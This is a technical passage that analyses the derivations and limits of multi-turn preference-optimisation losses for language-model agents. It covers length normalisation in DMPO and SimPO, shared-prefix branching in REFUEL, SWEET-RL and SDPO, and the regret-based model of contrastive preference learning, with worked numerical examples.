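With discounting, the number of copies is the discounted length, $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 5.22 for seven turns and 3.44 for four, which leaves 1.78 copies of $\beta\log Z$ after the subtraction. Shi and colleagues divide each discounted return by its own discounted length before comparing:

$$p(\tau^w \succ \tau^l \mid s_0) = \sigma\big(\bar R(\tau^w) - \bar R(\tau^l)\big), \qquad \bar R(\tau) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{T}}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t).$$

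The coefficients on the rewards add up to 1, so $\bar R$ is a weighted average. The average of a constant is the constant, so each side contains one copy of $\beta\log Z$, whatever its length, and the two copies cancel.

Any other constant added to every turn's reward cancels in the same way. Suppose each turn lowers the reward by 0.1 because it tries the user's patience. A ten-turn dialogue then loses 1.0 in total and a four-turn dialogue loses 0.4, but both averages fall by 0.1. Normalisation therefore removes this real penalty from the comparison along with the unwanted term.

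### The turn weights in the DMPO loss

To obtain the loss, one replaces each reward in $\bar R$ with $\beta$ times the log of the occupancy ratio. Since that ratio covers all the model's choices so far, collecting the terms gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)} - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)\right],$$

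$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^k = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The only difference from the ETO loss is the weight $\phi$. The occupancy penalty multiplies each turn's departure from the reference policy by the same weight. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are as follows.

| Turns in trajectory | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turn 7 | Total |
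|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 | | | | | 1.93 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.21 | | | | 2.37 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 3.58 |

As $\gamma$ approaches 0, every weight after the first approaches 0 too. The loss becomes single-turn DPO on the opening turn, although the label still comes from the whole trajectory. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weight approaches $(T-t)/T$, so a four-turn trajectory has weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Shi and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.99, nearly the full range between these limits.

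The last column of the table shows that the weights on the log-ratios add up to more for longer trajectories. They would add up to 1 for every trajectory if DMPO averaged the log-ratios, but it averages the rewards, and each reward stands for a growing sum of log-ratios. If training has raised the log-probability of every turn by 0.1 relative to the reference policy, the DMPO score is $0.24\beta$ for the four-turn trajectory and $0.36\beta$ for the seven-turn one, while the ETO loss gives $0.4\beta$ and $0.7\beta$. DMPO therefore reduces the influence of length but doesn't remove it. The total weight can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, so the influence also levels off in very long trajectories.

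### Average reward instead of total reward

Normalisation changes the model's predictions about which trajectory raters prefer. Suppose $\gamma$ is close to 1, and one trajectory has a total reward of 3 over ten turns while another has 2 over four. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters prefer the first 73% of the time. The normalised model uses the average rewards per turn, 0.3 and 0.5, and predicts that raters prefer the second 55% of the time.

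When only the outcome earns a reward, dividing by length favours shorter successes. A success with a reward of 1 has an average of 0.25 after four turns and 0.1 after ten. An agent that achieves half the goal in four turns, with an average of 0.125, therefore beats one that achieves all of it in ten. Discounting strengthens this preference because it also shrinks late rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two successes have averages of 0.21 and 0.06, so a reward of 0.3 after four turns beats a full success after ten.

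Some judgements do fit this model. For example, a company might rate each turn of a support conversation and average the ratings. Average quality may also be the right thing to judge when a conversation has no natural end and was cut off at an arbitrary point for rating, since the total depends mostly on where it was cut. If the two trajectories always have the same number of turns, the division only rescales the rewards, and changing $\beta$ can compensate for this.

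Researchers have applied DMPO to less suitable tasks. Shi and colleagues use an expert's trajectory as the preferred one and the fine-tuned model's attempt as the rejected one, and they evaluate agents by final reward. Suppose that in ScienceWorld, where the reward depends on completed subgoals, an expert completes every subgoal in fourteen turns and the fine-tuned model completes half of them in five. The average reward per turn is 0.07 for the expert and 0.10 for the fine-tuned model, so under the normalised preference model, raters would be more likely to prefer the attempt that the dataset labels as rejected.

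Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteCoder-Terminal*, used DMPO to train a four-billion-parameter command-line agent. They let the agent attempt each of 602 synthetic tasks twice and kept the pairs in which the two attempts passed different shares of the automatic checks. They labelled the attempt with the larger share as preferred, regardless of how many turns it took. The labels therefore rank attempts by total achievement, while the derivation of the loss assumes that they rank attempts by achievement per turn.

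In both cases the loss still pushes the policy towards the labelled winner, so training may well help. But the derivation no longer guarantees that the best policy for the loss is also best for the score the developers measure.

Developers who want faster agents can express this in the labels. Truong and colleagues construct preferences from scores that combine the final reward with the number of tool calls and the length of the trajectory. This lets them choose how much an extra turn should count against a better result, whereas dividing by length fixes that trade-off in advance.

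### Keeping the total

A fixed turn limit can cancel a constant $Z$ without changing the preference model. Suppose the limit is $N$ turns, and an agent that finishes early stays in the absorbing state that Xiong and colleagues suggest. Both trajectories then contain $N$ turns, so the constants cancel in the ordinary comparison of returns.

The padding does affect the weights. The occupancy ratio at a waiting turn still includes all the choices made before the agent finished, so turn $t$ has a weight of

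$$\sum_{k=t}^{N-1}\gamma^k = \frac{\gamma^t-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

in both trajectories. The weight depends on the turn limit but not on the trajectory's own length. With deterministic transitions and discounted returns, this loss also has the right target once the flow constraints are included, because the comparison now meets the equal-length condition.

For the ordinary policy penalty, normalisation is worse than unnecessary. With deterministic transitions, the plain sum of log-ratios already works for trajectories of different lengths. If one divides each return by its number of turns, the starting value no longer cancels:

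$$\frac{R(\tau^w)}{T_w}-\frac{R(\tau^l)}{T_l} = \beta\left[\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)} - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right] + V(s_0)\left(\frac{1}{T_w}-\frac{1}{T_l}\right).$$

A success in four turns and a failure in seven differ by 0.25 in average reward. If $V(s_0) = 0.5$, the starting value accounts for 0.054 of that difference. Averaging the log-ratios in the ETO loss would therefore add a term that the plain sum doesn't have.

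### Is the discount counted twice?

Kong and colleagues make two objections to DMPO in an appendix to their SDPO paper. The first is that the discount appears in both the occupancy measure and the preference model. They argue that a trajectory's reward should count every state-action pair equally, regardless of when it occurs.

But the discount in the occupancy measure determines which policy is optimal, while the one in the preference model describes how much weight raters give to early and late rewards. Raters could weigh all turns equally even if the developers discount later ones, and a plain sum is as much an assumption about raters as a discounted one. Using the same $\gamma$ in both places also keeps the telescoping sum exact when transitions are deterministic.

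Shi and colleagues' use of the discount is harder to defend, because they choose $\gamma$ by how well the trained agent performs, without evidence about raters. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a ten-turn task that rewards only the outcome, the final reward has a weight of about $10^{-9}$ in $\bar R$. Taken literally, the model then predicts that raters choose between success and failure almost at random. Shi and colleagues argue that small values of $\gamma$ reduce the influence of late turns in rejected trajectories full of repeated or meaningless actions. This may be a good practical reason to weight the turns this way, but it is independent of the partition function.

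### Is the normalisation heuristic?

Shi and colleagues do normalise by length without explaining why this is allowed or what effect it has, so the second objection is correct. No algebra leads from comparing totals to comparing averages, and the paper replaces the first preference model with the second when $Z$ fails to cancel. Given the new model and a constant $Z$, the cancellation is exact, so the weak point is the assumption that raters compare averages.

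Kong and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing segments of equal length, and write that they know of no theoretical framework for comparing segments of unequal length. For complete trajectories with deterministic transitions, the soft-value derivation by Xiong and colleagues already supports unequal lengths without normalisation.

The appendix also omits the factor $\gamma^t$ from the original paper's weights. Kong and colleagues give $\phi(t,T) = (1-\gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma^T)$. For three turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, this yields 1, 0.70 and 0.37 instead of 1, 0.63 and 0.30. The omission changes the weights much more when $\gamma$ is small. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the original weights are 1, 0.10 and 0.01, while the printed ones are 1, 0.99 and 0.90. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the loss with the printed weights becomes the ETO loss instead of single-turn DPO.

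The omission of $\gamma^t$ looks like a slip, because the normalised preference model that Kong and colleagues print just before the loss leads to the version that includes it. Peng and colleagues print the original weights, counting turns from 1. If Kong and colleagues trained their DMPO baseline with the formula in their appendix, they compared SDPO with a loss that differs from the original DMPO loss.

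### Token-level normalisation has a different purpose

Dividing by length is also common in training on single responses, where the length is the number of tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability of a response's tokens as its reward:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

SimPO has no reference policy and no KL penalty. Its loss subtracts a fixed margin from the difference in rewards, so the preferred response's reward has to exceed the other's by that margin.

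Meng and colleagues give two reasons for averaging, neither of which involves the partition function. First, longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so when the preferred response is longer, a loss based on totals has to inflate the probability of long text to rank that response first. When they removed the normalisation, the model produced longer and worse answers. Second, they want the training reward to resemble the average log-likelihood that roughly guides generation. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs.

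Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference policy and divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) explains that log-ratios tend to grow with length, which leads ordinary DPO to favour long and often worse responses. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of length-normalised losses, including a version of DPO, for training the LFM2 language models.

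*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two problems separately. A language model's output probabilities always sum to one, so the paper adds a penalty for changing the total probability of the responses in the training data. It averages over tokens to make this penalty more stable and reduce length bias.

### Does DMPO explain why SimPO works?

Shi and colleagues claim that their derivation explains why length normalisation works in SimPO, by showing that normalisation helps eliminate the partition function. But SimPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so both share one partition function, which cancels without dividing by length.

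Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show this for an objective without a reference policy. They add a bonus for entropy to the expected reward. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and the reward of a response is

$$r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x) + \alpha\log Z(x).$$

The last term cancels as in DPO, which leaves the difference in total log-probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün then add length normalisation and the margin to arrive at SimPO. They stress that these are practical modifications and that neither follows from the derivation. They consider normalisation necessary because SimPO has no reference probabilities to offset the raw log-probabilities.

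Dividing the complete reward by length would bring the partition function back. The two rewards would then contain $\alpha\log Z(x)/|y_w|$ and $\alpha\log Z(x)/|y_l|$, which differ whenever the lengths differ. The same applies to length-normalised DPO, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$.

Length normalisation does cancel a length-dependent term if SimPO is given an implicit reference policy, but that term comes from the reference policy, not the partition function. *AlphaDPO* (2024) interprets SimPO as DPO with a reference model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the vocabulary has $M$ tokens, the log-ratio of a response is $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + |y|\log M$. The second term grows by $\log M$ with every token, which is about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Dividing by length turns it into a constant, which cancels when two responses are compared. This term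 is easy to calculate from the vocabulary size, unlike the sum over rewards that makes the partition function hard to compute.

Even with a uniform reference, DMPO's derivation would not produce SimPO's loss. If each token of a 200-token response is treated as a turn and $\gamma$ approaches 1, the DMPO weights fall from 1 at the first token to 0.005 at the last and add up to 100.5. SimPO gives every token a weight of 0.005, for a total of 1.

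### Responses of unlimited length

*The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (Malladi, 2024) points out that the sum defining $Z(x)$ may be infinite if responses can have any length. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of ending the response after each token, so that responses average 100 tokens, and let $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward grows by more than about 0.001 per token, $e^{r/\beta}$ grows faster than the probability of long responses shrinks, so $Z(x)$ is infinite and the formula for the optimal policy is undefined. A limit on length makes the sum finite again, but the longest responses may still dominate it.

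Malladi bases the argument for normalisation on how preference labels are produced. Developers often let another language model choose the preferred response, and such models tend to favour longer text. If their reward is proportional to length, dividing by length recovers the quality per token. Malladi describes this as an intuition that works backwards from the idea of length normalisation, and notes that the corrected reward is not guaranteed to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

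This argument depends on a length bias that tasks with automatic scoring need not have. A program that checks the final state of a shopping order gives no extra credit for additional turns, so dividing by the number of turns would create a bias towards short trajectories.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that averaging can also hurt with single responses. They weight each token's log-ratio by the attention it receives when the model judges the response, and multiply by the response's length so that the weights add up to the number of tokens. In one test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they dropped this multiplier, which turned the sum into an average, and raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate.

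The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, fell from 52.1% to 44.6%, and the score on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, fell from 7.19 to 6.79. On AlpacaEval, the raw win rate fell from 58.3% to 55.7%, but the length-corrected win rate rose from 60.8% to 62.0%. Huang and colleagues suspect the scores fell because the normalised objective maximises average reward per token at the expense of total reward, but they did not test this explanation separately. Training responses average about 360 tokens, so the new $\beta$ roughly preserves the overall scale, and a mismatch in scale is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

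## Why does comparing continuations of a shared prefix help, and what does it cost?

Length normalisation removes a term by changing the preference model. Developers can instead change the data so that both sides of a comparison continue the same history. The value of that history then cancels, as the prompt's partition function does in single-turn DPO. If the loss covers only the next turn, no other term remains, even when users reply unpredictably.

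### Two turns from one history

With random replies, the score of a turn is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. This score is called the turn's Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, and the turn's scaled log-ratio under the optimal policy is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. For two turns $a$ and $b$ from the same state, the subtraction removes $V(s)$:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(b\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

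The Q-value already averages over the possible replies, and the loss contains no later turn that depends on which reply arrives, so no luck term remains.

In the two-branch example with a random reply, A has a Q-value of 0.347 and B has a Q-value of 0. Their log-ratios under the optimal policy, 0.158 and −0.188, also differ by 0.347 before rounding.

A shared prefix also helps when both continuations run to the end of the episode. Both sides share any luck before the branch, so it cancels and only the luck of later replies remains. For example, if two trajectories both pass through the lucky state and differ only in the second turn, their returns differ by $\ln 3$, and so do their summed log-ratios.

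### What the label has to measure

The identity compares expected returns, but a rater or a program usually sees one outcome. Sharing a prefix does not correct labels that reward a lucky guess. In the restaurant example, the assistant either asks for a time or guesses one, starting from the same history. When the higher return decided the label, training still favoured guessing, even though it was the worse choice on average.

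If the loss contains only one turn, the model's own later choices add noise to the return, as the user's replies do. A whole-trajectory loss accounts for the model's choices through their log-ratios, but a single-turn loss has no such terms. One rollout (a continuation sampled to the end of the episode) is therefore a noisy label even in a deterministic environment.

Judging the turn by its appearance avoids this noise but may measure the wrong thing. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare candidate turns in programming dialogues. Length and format easily swayed the model's choices, which took too little account of whether a turn helped to complete the task. A separately trained value function did no better in one example, where it gave a confusingly worded question on the second of ten turns a 97% chance of leading to success.

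The label also depends on which policy finishes the dialogue. In the random-reply example, the average return after A is 0.275 if the reference policy takes the second turn and 0.412 if the optimal policy does. The Q-value of 0.347 is 0.412 minus the penalty for deviating from the reference policy. Methods that estimate returns without this penalty therefore target something somewhat different from the Q-value in the identity.

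### Squared error and logistic loss

Let $D$ be the observed difference in return between two continuations, and $m$ the difference in scaled log-ratios that the model assigns to their first turns. The squared error $\mathbb{E}[(m-D)^2]$ is smallest at $m = \mathbb{E}[D]$, the difference in expected return, so noise in individual rollouts averages out.

A logistic loss on win-or-lose labels is smallest where $\sigma(m)$ equals the probability of winning, so the best $m$ depends on how often one turn wins but not by how much. For guessing minus asking, $D$ is 0.2 with probability 0.6 and −0.8 with probability 0.4, so its mean is −0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the losses give the following policies.

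| Loss and label | Fitted difference m | Probability of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the difference in return | −0.200 | 12% |
| Logistic, higher return wins | 0.405 | 98% |
| Logistic, Bradley-Terry labels from single returns | −0.185 | 14% |
| Logistic, higher average of ten returns wins | −2.89 | Almost 0% |

Only squared error recovers the optimum exactly. Bradley-Terry labels come close, but the sigmoid is nonlinear, so averaging it over noisy differences doesn't give its value at the average difference.

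Using more rollouts per label corrects the order of the two turns but not the size of the gap. With ten rollouts, guessing wins only about 5% of the untied comparisons. Under the logistic loss, such a lopsided result implies a large difference in return, so training pushes the probability of guessing close to zero. With unlimited rollouts, the fitted margin would grow without limit. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection to hard pairwise preferences. Its method, TreeOPSD, gives each sampled turn a finite target and stops adjusting the policy once it reaches that target.

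Squared error requires numerical scores, which a person who only picks the better dialogue does not provide. It also requires enough data to average out the noise. The standard deviation of $D$ here is 0.49, so estimating its mean with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 pairs. A neural network can pool evidence from similar histories, but how well it does so depends on the task.

### Step pairs and search trees

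Researchers first used shared prefixes widely for mathematical reasoning. Xiong and colleagues survey several such methods. In Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues (2024) ask GPT-4 to find the first wrong step in a solution, and train on pairs of individual steps. Other researchers use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and uses their final results to estimate the value of each step. They then pair a high-value next step with a low-value one after the same prefix and apply the original DPO loss.

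Tree search combines the outcomes of many rollouts, so its estimate of a step's value doesn't depend on just one. However, these estimates usually leave out the KL penalty on later steps, and turning them into hard labels discards the size of the difference between two steps. Xiong and colleagues compare whole trajectories but note that their method could also learn from partial trajectories with shared prefixes. Step pairs are still used to train agents. For example, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) applies DPO to preferred and rejected steps, with new data from the latest policy in each round.

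### REFUEL: regressing on the difference in return

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, build squared-error regression into a multi-turn method called REFUEL. In each round, the current policy $\pi_k$ converses with a simulated user. The algorithm picks a turn at random, returns to the history before it and lets the policy continue again from there. Both conversations run to the end, and a reward model scores each one as a whole. The new policy minimises

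$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(b\mid s)}{\pi_k(b\mid s)} - \big(R_a-R_b\big)\right)^2\right],$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two turns at the branch, and $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the scores of the full conversations. Each score is an unbiased estimate of the expected return after its turn, so the regression has the right mean without a separate value network. Gao and colleagues point out that this works with random user replies.

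REFUEL's Q-value is the plain expected return when the current policy finishes the dialogue. The penalty is also measured from the current policy, so the reference moves every round. In the random-reply example with $\beta = 1$, starting from the reference policy, the exact update raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.57 in the first round and to 0.67 in the second, which overshoots the fixed-reference optimum of 0.586. Further rounds approach the policy with the highest reward, which always picks A and then the good action where there is one. Keeping the model close to its starting point would require limiting the number of rounds or adding a penalty measured from a fixed reference.

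Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds when the regression is imperfect. At least one policy produced during training performs nearly as well as any comparison policy whose states and turns the training data cover. The maximum gap in performance grows with the regression error and the number of turns, and shrinks with more training rounds.

They tested REFUEL on conversations of up to five turns, training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to simulate the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original eight-billion model on 500 test prompts. After two rounds of training, the REFUEL model won 56.6% of comparisons on average. At turns four and five, its win rate was also higher than the 70-billion model's.

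Two of the baselines start from histories in an existing dataset and sample two continuations with the current policy. Training on this data gives a win rate of 52.7% with DPO's logistic loss and 54.2% with squared error. That order fits the theory, but with 500 prompts the sampling error of a win rate at any one turn is about two percentage points. REFUEL's first round also uses squared error and reaches 56.3%, mainly because it branches from the model's own conversations instead of those in the dataset. Part of REFUEL's advantage therefore comes from training on the kind of histories the model will encounter.

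This effect was much larger in one test where the user's questions were fixed in advance. On the UltraInteract dataset, squared-error training on branches from old dialogues won 34% of comparisons, while REFUEL won 80%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, the figures were 79% and 83%. A shared prefix makes a comparison valid at that prefix, but the model may still learn little about the situations its own responses lead to.

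### SWEET-RL: ranking turns with a learned critic

Zhou and colleagues train a critic, a second language model that scores individual turns, so that they don't have to continue each branch to the end. In one of their tasks, an agent writes a Python function from a vague description and can question a simulated user for up to ten rounds. Success depends on how the function performs on ten hidden tests.

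The critic has access to the reference solution, but the agent does not. Zhou and colleagues train the critic on pairs of complete trajectories for the same task, with a Bradley-Terry loss on the summed turn scores. For a given dialogue history, they then sample 16 candidate turns from the agent and rank them with the critic. They pick a random turn from the top half as the preferred response and one from the bottom half as the rejected response. They train the agent on these pairs with the standard DPO loss, without any new replies from the user.

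The value of the shared history cancels in this last step, but random replies now cause a problem in training the critic. Zhou and colleagues justify the critic's loss by telescoping a sum of advantages. Their proof assumes deterministic transitions, but their simulated user is a language model, so its replies may vary. The critic can predict these replies better with the reference solution, which probably removes some of the randomness. For example, it can easily predict a user's answer about an edge case from the finished code, which is hard to do from the conversation alone.

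This extra knowledge can also mislead the agent. A critic that knows the restaurant customer wants a table at seven would rank guessing seven above asking, although the assistant could not have known the time. If such guesses are right in 60% of tasks, training with DPO on hard rankings again favours guessing. Zhou and colleagues prove that advantages computed with hidden information, when averaged over that information, give an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient (the direction that raises expected reward). This guarantee no longer holds if the turns are ranked before averaging.

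The problem may be small in programming, because an agent is unlikely to guess several unstated requirements correctly. In the published examples, the trained agent asks questions until it has the information it needs. Its success rate was 40.4%, compared with 34.4% for multi-turn DPO on whole trajectories. Without the reference solution, the rate fell to 31.2%, so branching alone does not explain the gain. The critic also needed plenty of data, and with 3,000 training samples the method did worse than multi-turn DPO.

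### SDPO and the value at the end of a segment

Kong and colleagues compare short segments instead of single turns or whole dialogues. Their agent plays social scenarios against a copy of itself or GPT-4o. For each dialogue with a goal score below 7 out of 10, the SDPO pipeline works as follows:

1. GPT-4o identifies a turn that mattered for the goal and could have been better.
2. The agent restarts from the history before that turn and completes five new dialogues.
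3. The pipeline keeps the one with the best goal score, using the relationship score to break ties, and discards the pair if neither score improves on the original.
4. GPT-4o selects the part of the better dialogue that made the difference, starting at the resampled turn. The pipeline takes a segment of equal length from the original.

If the branch is at turn $e$ and each segment contains $n$ turns by the agent, the loss is

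$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+n-1}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)\right)\right].$$

Kong and colleagues call the derivation rigorous because equal lengths cancel DMPO's constant partition function, but the formula behind that constant leaves out the flow constraints. The telescoping identity shows what the segment loss actually compares. With deterministic transitions, the log-ratios of a segment from $s_e$ to $s_m$ satisfy

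$$\beta\sum_{t=e}^{m-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=e}^{m-1}r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_m) - V(s_e).$$

The starting value $V(s_e)$ cancels because the segments share a history. As with any truncated trajectory, the end value $V(s_m)$ need not cancel, even when the segments have equal length. In 845 of the 1,019 training pairs, the selected segment stops before the dialogue ends.

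Whether this causes an error depends on what the preference label measures. SDPO's derivation assumes that preferences depend only on the rewards within each segment. In these social tasks, the score arrives at the end, so two segments that stop earlier would both have zero reward, and under that assumption raters should be indifferent between them. If the label instead reflects each segment together with what can follow it, the end values belong in the comparison and the loss is correct.

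In the deterministic two-branch example, if both branches are cut after the first turn and judged only by the reward so far, the labels split evenly and the trained policy picks A half the time. If the labels include the value of each continuation, A wins two-thirds of comparisons and the trained policy picks A with the optimal probability of 2/3.

SDPO's labels come from the scores of complete dialogues, so they account for a continuation. This supports the method better than the equal-length argument does, although one completed dialogue gives only a noisy estimate of $V(s_m)$. In the example, if the optimal policy finishes each dialogue and Bradley-Terry raters judge the results, the trained policy picks A 69% of the time, close to the 67% optimum. If the reference policy finishes the dialogues, the figure is 63%. With these labels, the segments could also differ in length.

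Random replies within a segment reintroduce the luck term. A segment with $n$ agent turns contains $n-1$ partner replies, so a single-turn segment has no luck term and longer segments have more luck. Most SDPO segments have three messages, two by the agent and one by its partner, so they contain much less uncorrected luck than whole dialogues. Their labels still depend on everything that happened after the segment.

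Selecting winners makes those labels less reliable. Suppose the flagged turn was harmless, and any continuation from that point has a 40% chance of success. The original dialogue failed, but at least one of five new attempts would succeed 92% of the time, so the pipeline would nearly always label the original turn as worse. Resampling several continuations after both turns and comparing their averages would show that neither turn was better, but it would require more rollouts.

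### Branching inside reinforcement learning

Recent agent training also uses trees without a DPO loss. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma et al., 2025) introduces Tree-GRPO, which samples a few complete trajectories, picks random turns within them and generates new endings from those points. It credits each branch by comparing its final reward with the average in its tree, and adds a second comparison with the average over all trees for the same task.

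Ji and colleagues prove that when every continuation counts as either a win or a loss, Tree-GRPO's gradient within a tree has the same form as that of step-level DPO, apart from a weight. Tree-GRPO's weight is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of winning, which makes its gradient exactly the gradient of $p$. Tree-GRPO therefore increases expected success directly, while DPO fits a difference in log-ratios. Tree-GRPO doesn't need a partition function to cancel because it never solves for the reward.

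Sharing prefixes also saves computation. Generating a new ending from a random turn takes about half the computation of a full trajectory on average, so two initial trajectories with two new endings each provide six trajectories for the computation of four. With this amount of computation, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.8% with the tree method and 31.8% with independent trajectories on questions that require several searches. Training collapsed when Ji and colleagues used only the comparisons within each tree, which they attribute to noisy averages over too few branches. With six new endings per tree, the same comparisons worked without the second average.

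Comparing two sampled turns also doesn't show whether both are better than the model's usual behaviour. When both are, DPO may raise the probability of one and lower that of the other, even though both should rise. TreeOPSD gives each turn its own target, which preserves the part of the update that the two turns share.

### What branching costs

Comparing continuations requires returning the environment to the branch point. Gao and colleagues call this trivial for text, since one can feed the partial conversation back into the model, but that is enough only when the transcript determines everything that matters. An agent that has sent an email or bought a ticket can't undo it by deleting messages, so developers need a simulator or a saved copy of the environment, including files and databases. SWEET-RL doesn't need either to rank turns because it never executes them, but this leaves the critic's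 errors unchecked.

Extra rollouts can take a lot of computation if every turn needs a reliable label. Sampling eight continuations from each turn of a ten-turn dialogue produces $8 \times (10+9+\cdots+1) = 440$ turns, as many as in 44 complete dialogues. REFUEL reduces the computation by choosing one turn at random and sampling one extra continuation, but this leaves more noise for the regression to average out. Starting from a fixed history also limits what the new dialogues can achieve. Kong and colleagues found that the best of five dialogues had an average goal score of 8.78 when the agent started afresh and 8.62 when it resumed before the error.

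The shared prefix gets no training signal, whether its turns were good or bad, because its log-ratios are identical on both sides and cancel. REFUEL therefore varies the branch point, whereas SDPO's branch point depends on where GPT-4o finds errors. By Kong and colleagues' count, 78% of these errors were in the first or third message. Later turns can still appear in the selected segments, but the comparison rarely begins there.

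If the branch point comes too late, the error sits in the shared prefix and goes uncorrected, although the comparison after the branch is still fair. If it comes too early, the rejected segment may end before the error, and training lowers the probability of harmless turns. Three of the SDPO researchers checked 40 pairs and on average judged 68% of GPT-4o's error locations correct, 27% ambiguous and 5% wrong. The SDPO paper also acknowledges that the rejected segments may contain harmless turns or miss some errors.

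Finally, ordinary conversation logs rarely contain two continuations of the same history. Two customers may both ask for a restaurant table, but their dialogues diverge as soon as they give different details. To use such logs, developers have to generate the missing continuation, usually with a simulated user in place of the real one. The two continuations then share a prefix, but the outcome of the comparison depends on how closely the simulated user matches the real one.

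## Can the leftover term be modelled or learned instead of cancelled?

Developers who can't generate matching continuations can instead assume that raters disregard luck, which keeps the luck term out of the comparison, or they can train a second model to estimate the state values behind the term.

### Comparing decisions instead of outcomes

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), assume that raters compare how good the decisions were. The advantage of a turn is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and raters add up the advantages in each trajectory:

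$$p(\tau^w \succ \tau^l) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t A(s_t^w,a_t^w) - \sum_t A(s_t^l,a_t^l)\Big).$$

Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, so this is the regret model of preferences. (Hejna and colleagues also discount later turns.)

Under the optimal policy, a turn's scaled log-ratio equals its advantage even when users are unpredictable, so adding up the turns gives

$$\sum_t A(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

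No state values are left over, so nothing has to cancel. The trajectories can start from different prompts, stop early or contain random replies.

Substituting this into the preference model gives the ETO loss again, so the loss is exact for random replies if the labels reflect regret. Hejna and colleagues derive it for an entropy bonus, with log-probabilities in place of log-ratios, and note that it extends to a reference policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) restates CPL with a KL version of the loss.

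In the restaurant example, guessing a time has an expected return 0.2 lower than asking. Raters who follow the regret model prefer the guess 45% of the time, whether or not it turned out to be right. A policy fitted to those labels guesses 12% of the time, which is the optimum.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited preferences of this kind. With limited data, many policies can fit the preferences equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the dataset. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a factor below 1, which rewards the policy for staying close to the recorded actions.

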